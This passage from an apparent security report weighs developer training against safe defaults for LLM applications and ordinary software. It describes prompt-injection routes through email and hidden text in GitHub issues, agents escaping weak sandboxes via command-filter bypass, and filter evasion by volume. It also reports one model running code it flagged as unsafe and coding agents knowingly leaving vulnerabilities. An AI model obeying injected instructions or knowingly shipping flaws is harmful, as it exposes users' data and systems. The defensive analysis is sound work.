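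David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. An outsider can't read the mailbox but the email assistant can read the whole of it, so the outsider writes to the assistant. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C argues that they can't fully repair a language model, because it can't reliably tell whose request it is reading. They can only make an attack less likely and less harmful.

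He writes only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that the current kind of model can be fully protected. They note that researchers have worked for over a decade on pictures altered to fool image-recognition models and still have no full solution. But they think the software around a model can stay secure even when the model is fooled. Neither text shows that a future kind of model couldn't keep instructions and data apart.

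David C has also noticed that many security professionals with web application experience assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection. Their earlier training may therefore mislead them. A developer who remembers parameterised queries may look for an equivalent, find a filter, switch it on and assume the problem is solved.

David C would have developers learn to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to work out the worst result. If an assistant has full access to an employee's mailbox, an outsider could read, send and delete anything the employee can. The developers would then reduce that access. If the company can't accept the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit an LLM.

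### Risks with a fix that a course can teach

Prompt injection is only one of the ten risks in the list OWASP (2026) published in August. The table follows the order and definitions from Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents. OWASP doesn't sort the risks by type of fix, so the answers in the last three columns are judgements based mainly on the protections it recommends.

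| Risk in the 2026 list | Does a complete fix exist? | Can a course teach it as a rule? | Could a platform supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | No | Only rules that limit the damage | Partly, by restricting tools and data |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure: private data reaches the wrong person | For some routes, such as opening another user's files | Yes for access checks, less so for what a model reveals in its answers | Partly, through access checks and key storage |
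| 3. Excessive agency: the model has more tools, access or independence than its task needs | Yes for surplus access, no for access the task needs | Yes: remove what the task doesn't need | Partly, but the builder has to define the task |
| 4. Supply chain: a model or component from elsewhere is compromised | No | Partly: check signatures and file hashes | Partly, by checking components |
| 5. Data and model poisoning: someone tampers with data the model learns from or looks up | No | Partly: control who can add data | Partly, by recording where data came from |
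| 6. Unbounded consumption: requests run up costs or overload the service | For costs, a hard spending cap | Yes | Yes, though the builder may have to choose the cap |
| 7. Misinformation: people or programs act on wrong output | No | Partly: check claims before acting on them | Partly, by supplying sources |
| 8. Hidden context exposure: users extract instructions and other text they weren't meant to see | For secrets, keep them out of that text | Yes | Partly, by scanning for secrets |
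| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the search that selects text for the model | For some, such as mixing up customers' data | Partly: check permissions on every search | Partly, by separating customers' data |
| 10. Improper output handling: other software trusts the model's output | Yes for many uses, such as showing text on a web page | Yes | Largely |

The last risk on the list has the best fix. Suppose an outsider gets the assistant to put code in a summary. If the company's web page inserts the summary without encoding it, the employee's browser may run the code. Encoding replaces certain characters so that the browser displays the code as text. Browsers, like databases, can keep text and commands separate, so this protection works whatever the model writes. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the previous edition, tells developers to treat the model like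 any other user and check what it sends to the rest of the software.

The same page recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. These work when the model supplies a value, such as a customer's name, but not when it writes the whole command, as in OWASP's example where a user asks a chat feature to delete every table. In that case the builder needs a database account that can't delete anything. A developer who memorised the rule but not the reason for it could easily apply it in the wrong place.

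At least one way of leaking keys is also simple to prevent. A key is a secret string that a program uses to prove to a service that it has permission. If a builder pastes the mail server's key into the model's instructions, anyone who gets the model to repeat those instructions may be able to use the key. The builder can instead keep the key in the ordinary code that contacts the mail server, so that it never enters the model's context. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP advises builders to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the model's hidden context.

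A missing login has an equally direct fix. The support worker who built a help desk agent without one can require colleagues to log in and limit the agent's access to what the person using it already has. Both protections work even if the model is fooled. But a login doesn't prevent prompt injection by email, because a stranger's message can still reach the agent when an honest employee is logged in.

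The ranking is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities each risk causes. According to Invicti, practitioners' votes determined three quarters of it, and public records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, determined the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used only the incident records. OWASP said, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

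If OWASP is right, the low count of reported injections would be mildly encouraging for developer education, because teams have to know about an attack before they can defend against it. But the count would also be low if victims didn't notice injections, didn't report them, or recorded them as something else, such as disclosure of private data.

### The email assistant, one protection at a time

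In this example, the first version of the email assistant can search, read, send and delete mail with the employee's full access. Its builder has just learned about prompt injection and goes through the usual advice, starting with the easiest step.

She begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, a guide for Android developers, suggests using it to define the model's role and limits. She writes that the assistant must answer customers' questions and must never follow orders in an email. This takes almost no work and may keep the assistant on topic. But the model receives her instructions and the attacker's in the same sequence of text, and may follow either. The assistant can still use all its tools, so a successful attack could do as much damage as before.

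Next, she marks the untrusted text. Her software puts each incoming email between tags and tells the model to treat anything inside them as information. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. She must also escape any closing tag within an email, which is the same kind of escaping that OWASP discourages for databases. Even if she does this perfectly, the model can still obey an instruction inside the tags.

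Filters that look for attacks come third. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see some value in filters based on a second model, because an attacker then has to fool two systems, but they note that such filters aren't guaranteed to catch every attack and sometimes block harmless messages. Many filters fail against attackers who adapt to them.

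An attacker can get past a filter by sending more emails, even without changing tactics. If a filter catches 95% of attack emails and each has an independent chance of getting through, someone who sends 20 has about a 64% chance that at least one reaches the model (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If the filter also blocks 1% of ordinary mail, an office that receives 500 ordinary messages a day misses about five of them. The builder can make the filter stricter, but it will then block more ordinary mail and leave more customers waiting for a reply.

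So far, she has only made it less likely that the model will be fooled. Her fourth step, human approval, can stop an action after the model has been fooled. An employee now has to confirm each deletion and each outgoing email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a fairly light burden for an email assistant, since the employee asked for the action and expects to see it. They warn against exempting mail to coworkers. The exemption would still keep data inside the company, but an attacker could use it to have the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

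Approval depends on the reviewer paying attention. An employee who confirms forty harmless replies a day may stop reading them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list tired or overloaded reviewers as a separate safety risk. Some changes are also hard to see in a draft. Approval probably helps more when the assistant asks rarely and shows exactly what it will do, including the recipient and any attachments.

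Her fifth step is to remove tools. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) uses the example of a tool that summarises email, which needs to read messages but not send them. If she removes the functions for sending and deleting, no wording in an email can make the tool do either. She can also narrow a tool instead of removing it. Android Developers suggests a function that finds one contact by name, so that the model never receives the whole address book.

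An outsider can still influence what the assistant writes. The assistant might leave an urgent message out of a summary, or produce a misleading draft that the employee copies and sends. Data could also leave the company without any email if the screen showing the assistant's answers loads outside content automatically, so the builder has to block that content too. The company has also given up automatic replies, which may have been the reason for building the assistant.

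### Separating reading from sending

To keep automatic replies, the builder can try to stop an email's text from controlling what the assistant does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for doing this. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the model plans to read the calendar and email the result to the boss's address, and the surrounding software blocks any other actions. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. In a variant, the model writes the plan as a short computer program, which allows more complicated tasks but has the same weakness.

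The dual LLM design uses one model that can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. When the second model drafts a reply to a customer's email, ordinary software stores the draft under a label such as `$VAR$`. The first model can then have the software send `$VAR$` to the customer without reading the draft, so instructions in the email can't reach it. But the second model read the email before writing the draft, so the draft may include any private information that model had access to. The draft could also contain instructions to a colleague or to the colleague's own assistant.

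Both designs have trouble with an example task from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, replying to an email with the information its sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, the reply goes to the attacker even when the assistant addresses it correctly. The plan has to let the assistant search the mailbox, and the attacker's email can influence what the assistant searches for.

The rule David C relays about outsiders' email helps here because it limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The builder could apply it with ordinary code that lets the assistant search only earlier correspondence with the customer it is answering. An attacker would then mostly recover messages he had already sent or received. But the assistant could no longer use internal documents to answer questions, and the company would have to work out how many questions need them.

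Stricter designs protect better but suit simpler jobs. To sort the mailbox, the builder could have a separate model read each email and return one category from a fixed list. A malicious email could still end up in the wrong folder, but it couldn't affect other emails or cause anything to be sent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce design. In their action-selector design, the model only matches the employee's request to an action on a fixed list and never sees the action's results, so a stranger's email can't reach it. That might suit an assistant that opens the right settings page, but not one that answers customers.

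The remaining design removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes an answer. It is meant for public chatbots, whose users may be the attackers, and would do little to protect an assistant whose user is an honest employee.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. That seems right for sending a schedule but less convincing for an assistant that handles whatever customers ask for, because one email may call for a refund and the next for a change of address. The paper's ten case studies illustrate designs but don't measure how often each version completes its tasks or resists an attack.

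These designs are also harder to teach than a parameterised query. A developer has to divide the task, decide which text to trust and write software that enforces the division. A small mistake could undo that division. The support worker who builds agents without code can't do this herself, though a platform could do some of it for her.

### Advice that conflicts or has aged

Developers who look for guidance will find sources that disagree about whether marking outside text as untrusted stops prompt injection. Android Developers says that clearly marking such text and handling it accordingly "prevents" indirect prompt injection, which arrives through content such as emails and web pages. David C warns readers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says marking only makes it harder. His account fits better with how models process text. The two sources agree on many practical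 steps, including fewer permissions, but a developer who believes that tags prevent injection has less reason to remove the tool that lets the model send information out.

The sources also order the steps differently. Android Developers starts with the system prompt and reaches permissions later. David C most emphasizes limits that ordinary software enforces, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list does the same. For a team with time for only two or three protections, the order may matter more than the full list.

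Some guidance becomes outdated because its labels change. In OWASP's 2025 edition, LLM06 meant excessive agency, but Respan reports that it now means unbounded consumption. If a company's checklist has only the entry "LLM06: done", the company may have capped its spending without restricting the assistant's permissions, or the reverse. The document has also grown from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo. It is more complete, but fewer builders will probably read all of it.

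A course could reduce this problem by spending less time on particular filters and list numbers and more on having builders write down what a stranger could do with each of the assistant's tools. Builders would need to repeat the exercise whenever they add a tool or connect a new data source.

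## What has been found in deployed LLM applications

If builders mainly lack knowledge, the flaws in deployed LLM applications should be ones that a better-informed builder would have avoided. In 2025 and 2026, researchers scanned or attacked thousands of deployed systems and found many flaws. They seldom asked the builders how the flaws got there, so we usually have to guess the causes from the code and the circumstances.

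### Two penetration tests by IBM researchers

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, with permission, and then asked the development teams what protections they had put in place (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

The first product helps developers fix bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss problems in threads called issues. When a developer adds a specific tag to an issue, the assistant receives the issue's full text and comments, along with a copy of the project's code. One or more agents look for the faulty code and suggest how to fix it. A second stage can then write the fix, which a developer reviews before adding it to the project.

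Anyone who can open an issue can therefore put text in front of the model, just as anyone can write to the email assistant. The researchers found that an outsider could influence the repair by describing an error that didn't exist, because the assistant often treated the issue as correct even when the code contradicted it. An outsider could also hide instructions in the issue, because certain text disappears when GitHub formats it for display. The developer who added the tag saw only the formatted page, while the assistant received the raw text.

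An outsider could also take control of the machine that ran the assistant. The assistant could run terminal commands, but its developers limited it to a list that excluded commands they considered dangerous, and they banned some options of the permitted ones. Several permitted commands have little-known features that can run other commands, so the researchers could still run whatever they liked. The assistant ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the system, but this one was poorly isolated. From inside it, the researchers connected to their own server and reached cloud storage that held copies of other projects.

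The second product is a platform on which users design and publish their own agents. The platform intentionally let users write and run tools in Python, but it did too little to contain their code. The code could contact any outside server, and the container held certificates and details of internal services. Files also remained after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read another's. When the researchers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still generated and ran it.

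### What the teams had assumed

The GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but users can't consent to instructions they can't see. The list of permitted commands was safe only if the team knew everything each command could do. The developers had also trusted the cloud's existing protection because the cloud had already hosted other applications. Its monitoring didn't flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The agent platform had few restrictions because its makers saw it as a playground and assumed that users would add protections before using an agent for real work.

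Several of these assumptions were misconceptions that a course could correct. A short demonstration of hidden text would probably have shown the first team that tagging an issue isn't informed consent. It is less clear that a course would have helped with the command filter, because the team knew that commands could be dangerous and had put some work into restricting them. No course could cover every obscure feature of every command, but one could teach developers to expect such a filter to fail and to run the tool in a sandbox.

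The playground assumption is partly a view about who is responsible for security. It was mistaken, because weak isolation endangered the platform and its other users, and no individual user could fix that.

Eykholt and colleagues argue instead that agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure. They think researchers should supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call, rather than expect developers to become experts. Such a sandbox would probably have limited the damage in both tests. But a team that trusts its existing cloud protection may see no reason to add one. Unless the supplier turns the sandbox on, someone still has to know enough to recognize the need for it.

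Two products are too few to show how common these misconceptions are. The teams also gave their reasons after the researchers had broken in, when it may have been easier to say they had trusted the cloud than to say they had run out of time. Some agent developers at IBM mentioned lack of time as an obstacle in interviews.

### Tool servers without a login

Scans cover far more systems, but in less detail. Most of the recent scans cover MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools to models through the Model Context Protocol. For example, one might let the email assistant search a mailbox. If that server is on the public internet and doesn't require a login, a stranger can use its tools without having to manipulate a model.

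Three studies report rates of missing authentication in MCP servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found live servers through search engines that index internet-connected systems, then contacted each one. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found live servers through eleven sources and attacked many of them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of servers in the public MCP registry for signs of flaws, and checked a sample of the results by hand to estimate how many were false alarms.

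| Study | Servers examined | Method | Share with missing authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Contacted each server | 40.6% |
| Padilla | 464 live servers found on July 21, 2026 | Contacted each server | 22.8% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers with available source code | Searched the code for patterns | 9.6%, or 6.8% after correcting for false alarms |

These rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Many servers in the registry run on the user's own computer, where strangers normally can't reach them. Kraishan also warns that scanners vary so much in accuracy that uncorrected rates from different studies aren't comparable.

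Padilla gives more prominence to a much higher figure. Of the 414 servers that underwent the full set of attacks, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to let one program act on their account with another service. But a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. Padilla also excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, which probably removed many of the better-protected ones.

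Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in how access was granted on all 119 OAuth servers they tested, but this sample may also be worse than average. They started with 1,118 servers that let new programs register automatically, and the ones they could not test included 316 with strict company access controls. Still, 114 of the 119 had the same serious flaw. They let anyone register a program and choose where the server would send the code that proves a user's consent. An attacker could therefore receive the code by persuading a user to click a link and approve the request.

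The risk from a missing login depends on what the server gives access to. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 of a company's customer records. The builder of a demonstration may have left out the login on purpose. The company meant its server to be internal, so its builder may not have known that it needed a login, may have forgotten to add one, or may have expected the network to keep outsiders out.

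All three studies attribute much of the problem to circumstances. Padilla explains that the protocol's designers first had local servers in mind, and that a standard command for creating a server produces one that is open by default. Kraishan also blames defaults in templates and frameworks. Zhou and colleagues add that the protocol went from requiring no authentication to a full OAuth scheme within about a year, and that many builders seem to have implemented only enough of the scheme to make connections work.

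These explanations are plausible, but the builders' lack of knowledge may also have contributed. A server may stay open because its builder doesn't know that the template leaves it open by default. A builder who knew could have added a login. Either better defaults or better teaching might therefore have secured the server, and a scan can't show which would have worked.

### Ordinary flaws in servers and applications

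Researchers also found many flaws of kinds that predate LLMs. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers, including an SQL injection in a document search tool. A parameterised query would have prevented the injection, and a short lesson might have taught the developer to use one.

Lack of training is a less likely cause of some flaws reported in *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for tools that could open files outside their intended scope by planting fake passwords and keys outside the folder each tool was supposed to use, then checking whether the tool would return them. They tested only selected candidates from a catalogue of 21,097 servers and confirmed 150 cases, so these figures don't show how common the flaw is.

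They also describe two vulnerabilities in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. In one, a tool for adding files to a project also accepted files from elsewhere on the computer, and a second tool could then show their contents. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, so its developers presumably understood the protocol and the danger of exposing files. Whoever wrote the tool may have assumed its library would reject outside files, but Huang and colleagues don't say.

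In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu (2025) collected the security advisories published on GitHub by 89 popular open-source LLM applications and three frameworks for running models. They found 21 advisories for the applications and 29 for the frameworks. The most common flaws in the applications were ordinary web flaws. Six let an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chose, and five let an attacker plant code in a page that other users would open. The researchers classed three flaws as specific to LLMs because those flaws exposed chats or keys for using a model, but even these came from missing or weak access checks.

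Many of these flaws have textbook fixes, which supports the case for developer education. But advisories are a poor guide to how common a flaw is. All 21 advisories came from ten of the 89 applications. The other 79 may be safer, or nobody may have examined them closely, or their maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing them. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues don't list prompt injection among the causes of the applications' flaws, although three advisories had no classification. Prompt injection may still have been present, since maintainers may not publish an advisory for a problem they can't fix.

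People also tend to report the most serious flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 24 vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, most of them critical or high in severity. Command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command on the server, is one of the three types that make up most of the entries. But in Kraishan's much larger sample, about 0.2% of servers had it after correction for false alarms, compared with 6.8% for missing authentication. A course based on the catalogue could spend most of its time on a rare flaw. That might be justified if the flaw does much more damage than common ones.

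### Apps made with AI app builders

AI app builders write and publish a whole app from a user's description. Many of their users have little programming experience, so a lack of knowledge should matter most here. Not all of these apps contain an LLM, so they are only indirect evidence about LLM applications.

Apps made with Lovable, one of the best-known services, often keep their data in a database that visitors' browsers contact directly. The database key is public, so row-level security rules are supposed to control which records each visitor can read. Without them, a visitor may be able to read everyone's records. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes a March 2025 scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. A script visited each project's homepage, recorded the page's requests for data, and changed them to request all the data. It found inadequate rules in 170 projects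 (10.3%). Some owners may have intended their data to be public, and the script could have missed other gaps because it visited only homepages.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a catalogue entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. But a customer who has never heard of row-level security is unlikely to check for it, so ignorance is a likely cause of many of these exposures. Lovable could also have prevented them by making its product write the row-level security rules.

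Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined a wider range of flaws in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source apps written almost entirely by Lovable or by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and randomly chose 200 of the 984 web apps that were live. AI tools searched the code for vulnerabilities, and two researchers checked each candidate against the code and the live site. They confirmed at least one vulnerability in 182 apps (91%) and an access control failure in 128 (64%). One app exposed a healthcare provider's customer information. The earlier scan looked for only one flaw, so these rates don't show that apps got worse after 2025.

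Deng and colleagues also tried to identify the cause of each vulnerability from the code, its history and its comments. They attributed 63.4% to gaps in the knowledge of the user or the coding agent, 23.1% to putting quick results before security, and 13.5% to forgetting something. In some cases the cause is clear. One project's instructions told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which just shifts each letter along the alphabet, so whoever wrote them didn't understand encryption. In another app, a comment in the login code said that the password check still had to be added, so ignorance can't explain why it was missing.

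The cause is less clear in most cases. Of the 752 vulnerabilities that the researchers attributed to a lack of knowledge, 658 were missing protections that the user hadn't requested. A missing protection looks the same whether the agent didn't know about it or knew about it and left it out.

The researchers' follow-up experiment suggests that many of these did not result from gaps in the agent's knowledge. They chose 70 vulnerabilities and had an agent repeat the task that had produced each one. With a short, non-expert request, the vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%, and for the unrequested protections the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The added words contained no security information, so the agent must often have had the knowledge without using it, much like the freelancers who stored passwords securely only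 when asked. In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent explicitly recognised the risk and still left the flaw in. However, the experiment used versions of GPT-5.6, and the agents that originally built the apps may have known less.

The vulnerability returned more often, in 45.7% of runs, when the request gave detailed technical instructions. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the details too literally and used less of its own judgement. A course that taught people to write more technical requests could therefore do harm unless it also taught them to include security requirements.

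Builders may also accept a flaw to save money. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports that some builders on sites that host AI models protected their apps with a password check in code that anyone could read. One likely reason is that Replicate, one of these sites, waives certain start-up charges for public apps. A builder might know the check is weak and still prefer the lower bill.

### Data that would link training to flaws

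These scans don't record what security training the builders had, so an overall rate can't show whether training helps. For example, suppose a fifth of builders are trained. If they leave 20% of their servers open and the others leave 45% open, the overall rate is 40%. It is also 40% if training makes no difference and both groups leave 40% open.

Most scans also measure exposure, not exploitation. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counts 320,102 LLM services that anyone on the internet can reach, but the owners may have deliberately made some of them public. Researchers who find a vulnerability usually stop before taking any data, for ethical reasons, and they can rarely tell whether an attacker had already exploited it.

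When researchers report a flaw to a system's owner, they could collect some of the missing information by asking whether the builder had security training, which template the builder used, and whether anyone had noticed the problem. For comparison, they would need to ask the same questions about similar systems without the flaw. Even then, builders who choose to take a course may be more careful to begin with.

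A company that runs an app builder could get much stronger evidence, because it knows who made each app and can test all of them. It could show a short lesson on database access rules to a random half of its new users, then scan both groups' apps some months later. If the lesson halved the 10.3% rate from the 2025 scan, about 420 apps in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To compare the two remedies directly, the company could give a third group safe access rules by default and no lesson. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's figure of more than 100,000 new apps a day, so finding enough apps should not be difficult.

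## Safe defaults in ordinary software

The main alternative to teaching developers about security is to change their tools so that the ordinary way of writing a program is also the safe way. Google has done this for several common flaws. The best-documented is cross-site scripting (XSS), which lets an attacker run code inside someone else's web page.

### Code that doesn't compile

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) explains cross-site scripting (XSS) with a search page that shows visitors what they searched for. The page takes the search term from its web address and inserts it with `innerHTML`, which makes the browser treat the text as HTML. An attacker writes a link to the page with JavaScript in place of the search term and posts the link on another site. When a visitor clicks it, the attacker's code runs as if it belonged to the search site. It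 can read the visitor's private information there and send it to the attacker.

A developer can prevent this by making the text harmless before inserting it, and a course can teach her how. Kern (2024) argues in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* that education is not enough, because a large web application can have hundreds of places where the same mistake is possible. If a developer handled 99.5% of 500 such places correctly, she would still leave two or three flaws, and an attacker needs only one. She also may not be able to tell whether another team has already cleaned the text her code receives.

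Google's engineers read the specifications for web pages and listed the functions that can run text as code. They changed the compiler, the program that checks and translates code before release, to reject code that calls those functions. Developers instead use versions that accept only values of a special type. The replacement for inserting HTML, for example, takes a `SafeHtml` value and rejects ordinary text.

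Developers can create a `SafeHtml` value only with approved functions. One accepts text that the developer typed into the program, which an outsider can't change. Another removes anything that could run as code, and a third fills in a template and encodes each inserted value. The compiler therefore only has to check the type, which is quicker than tracing where each piece of text came from. The search page above would not compile, and the error message would usually suggest a fix.

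Developers occasionally need something the approved functions can't produce. They can request an exemption, and a security specialist reviews the code before adding the file to a central list. Developers can't turn the check off without approval, so it is an enforced protection as well as a default.

Google's database interfaces use the same method against SQL injection. They accept a command only as a `TrustedSqlString`, which developers have to build from trusted text such as the program's own source code. User input has to go in through a placeholder, so developers don't need to remember to parameterise queries.

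### What Google reports about its own results

According to Kern's 2024 article, Google used to find tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. A decade later, it found only a few across all the applications built on its new frameworks. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) reports that hundreds of applications together averaged less than one XSS report a year, and that applications using the new database interfaces had no SQL injection reports for more than a decade. The XSS figure for the new frameworks is slightly higher in the 2024 article, perhaps because it includes older components that are exempt from the checks.

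Google's own employees published all of these figures, and outsiders can't easily check them. A low number of reports could also mean that few people are looking for XSS flaws, but that seems unlikely because Google has paid outside researchers millions of dollars for reporting them.

If adoption had made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 to 1 between two years would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But this team was among the first to follow the new practices strictly, so it may have been unusually careful in other ways.

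XSS made up a falling share of the company's serious vulnerability reports after the checks became mandatory in 2018. A growing share of the remaining XSS flaws came from exempt old code, even though there was less and less of it. That suggests new code had become safer, but better training could produce the same pattern, since it also affects new code more than old.

While Google introduced the checks, it also taught its developers by running a company-wide awareness campaign in October 2018, maintaining documentation and assigning specialists to answer questions. Kern argues that an error message at the moment of the mistake guides developers better than a one-off course, but cites no trial comparing the two. Google's results therefore come from both enforcement and teaching, although Kern's account of the earlier years suggests that teaching alone had not been enough.

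The checks don't seem to have created much work for the specialists. In the early months of the company-wide programme, they received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average, while Google's developers were making about 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript files.

### Nine versions of one website

*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compares protections that work automatically with ones that developers have to add. It examines nine versions of a small community website where members take a personality test and look for people to contact. A different professional team wrote each version in 30 hours for a programming contest. The organisers had not mentioned security, but all the developers were familiar with it from their jobs.

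Finifter read the code of every version and confirmed each suspected vulnerability by writing an attack. The researchers also ran an automated attack tool and found 91 vulnerabilities with the two methods combined.

They then looked at what protection each team's frameworks offered. Some protections were on by default. Others were opt-in, so the developer had to turn them on once for the whole site. Manual protections were functions the developer had to call every time. The table shows how many sites had each of three site-wide flaws.

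| Flaw | Protection on from the start | Opt-in protection | Manual protection | No protection offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure login sessions | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | No such sites | 2 of 2 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 0 of 1 | No such sites | 0 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Insecure password storage | 0 of 1 | 4 of 4 | No such sites | 3 of 4 |

No site had a flaw that its frameworks guarded against by default. Opt-in protection worked for login sessions but not for passwords, because none of the four teams that could have turned on secure password storage did so. There may have been only two such teams, since Finifter and Wagner say elsewhere that they found no PHP framework with this option.

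Most of the 91 vulnerabilities were of kinds that can occur many times in one site, such as XSS. In 37 cases, the team's own frameworks included a manual protection that would have prevented the vulnerability. They included an automatic one, whether opt-in or on by default, in only two cases. In 30 cases, the developers had used the manual protection correctly elsewhere. They evidently knew how to use it, so a tool that applied it everywhere would probably have helped more than teaching them again.

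The contrast between 37 and 2 exaggerates the advantage of automatic protection. Hardly any of the teams' frameworks offered automatic protection against XSS, so developers had few opportunities to bypass it. One team's site also had 33 of the 91 vulnerabilities. The teams chose their own frameworks, and more careful teams may have chosen more protective ones. Finifter and Wagner ran 19 statistical tests, got significant results from three, and describe even their strongest findings as suggestive.

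### Android's change of programming language

Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory that they shouldn't, such as memory they have already released. Attackers can sometimes use these memory-safety errors to take control of a device. The rule against using released memory is easy to learn but hard to follow. As Kern's 2024 article shows, a developer may release memory without knowing that a distant part of the program, written by someone else, still uses it.

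Languages such as Java, Go and Rust prevent almost all memory-safety errors. Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favour them for new code. Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Kern. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. Because these figures are shares, an increase in other vulnerabilities could account for some of the fall.

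Vander Stoep also compares memory-safety vulnerabilities per line of code. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the team has found one potential vulnerability of this kind, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One case is too few for a precise rate, and people have had longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code contained ten such vulnerabilities, its rate would still be about 500 times lower.

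Differences in developers' knowledge probably don't explain much of this gap, since many Android developers write both Rust and C++. Rust also seems to save them time. Reviews of Rust changes take about 25% less time than reviews of C++ changes, and the team rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Managers who would refuse to delay a launch for security might accept a protection that speeds up the work.

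### Defaults that developers turned off

Android had less success with encrypted connections. In 2016, Google let developers control certificate checks through a settings file, much as Fahl and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. In 2018, Android 9 began blocking unencrypted connections by default, but developers could allow them again with one line in a file.

*Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman et al., 2021) examined what developers did with these settings in 1,335,322 free apps. Its best-known result is that 88.87% of the 99,212 apps with a custom security settings file weakened the defaults. Developers often create such a file because they want to change a default.

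A better measure counts only the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later, which had the encrypted default. Of these, 84,060 allowed unencrypted connections through the settings file, and 174,369 did so through an older option. Android ignores the older option if the file exists, so the two groups should hardly overlap. Together they make up about 46% of the apps. Slightly more than half kept the default, but the study doesn't show how many of those would have used encryption without it.

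Many developers had little reason to turn the protection off. In 8,935 apps, developers allowed unencrypted connections to particular sites even though a valid encrypted connection was available. In another 1,609 apps, developers had copied a passage from an advertising company's instructions that allowed unencrypted connections everywhere, and had left in the placeholder address `example.com`.

Oltrogge and colleagues ran some of the apps and watched their traffic, because an app that allows unencrypted connections doesn't necessarily send anything sensitive over them. Of 20 randomly chosen apps that had turned the default off, 13 sent user data without encryption. This was mostly advertising and tracking data, but two of the apps sent usernames and passwords. They also tested 20 apps that seemed likely to handle sensitive data, and 11 sent login details unencrypted.

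The problem has continued. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) reports that about 20% of the shopping apps it covers transmitted unencrypted data.

Google had also announced that its app store would reject apps with dangerous certificate-checking code. Oltrogge and colleagues submitted apps with 18 variations of such code, and the store accepted 16.

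The two Google programmes differ in who can make an exception. A Google employee who wants to use a banned web function has to convince a specialist, whereas an outside app developer could allow unencrypted connections without asking anyone. But Google can't review millions of outside apps as closely as its own code, and some developers need to connect to servers that don't support encryption.

### What a default can't supply

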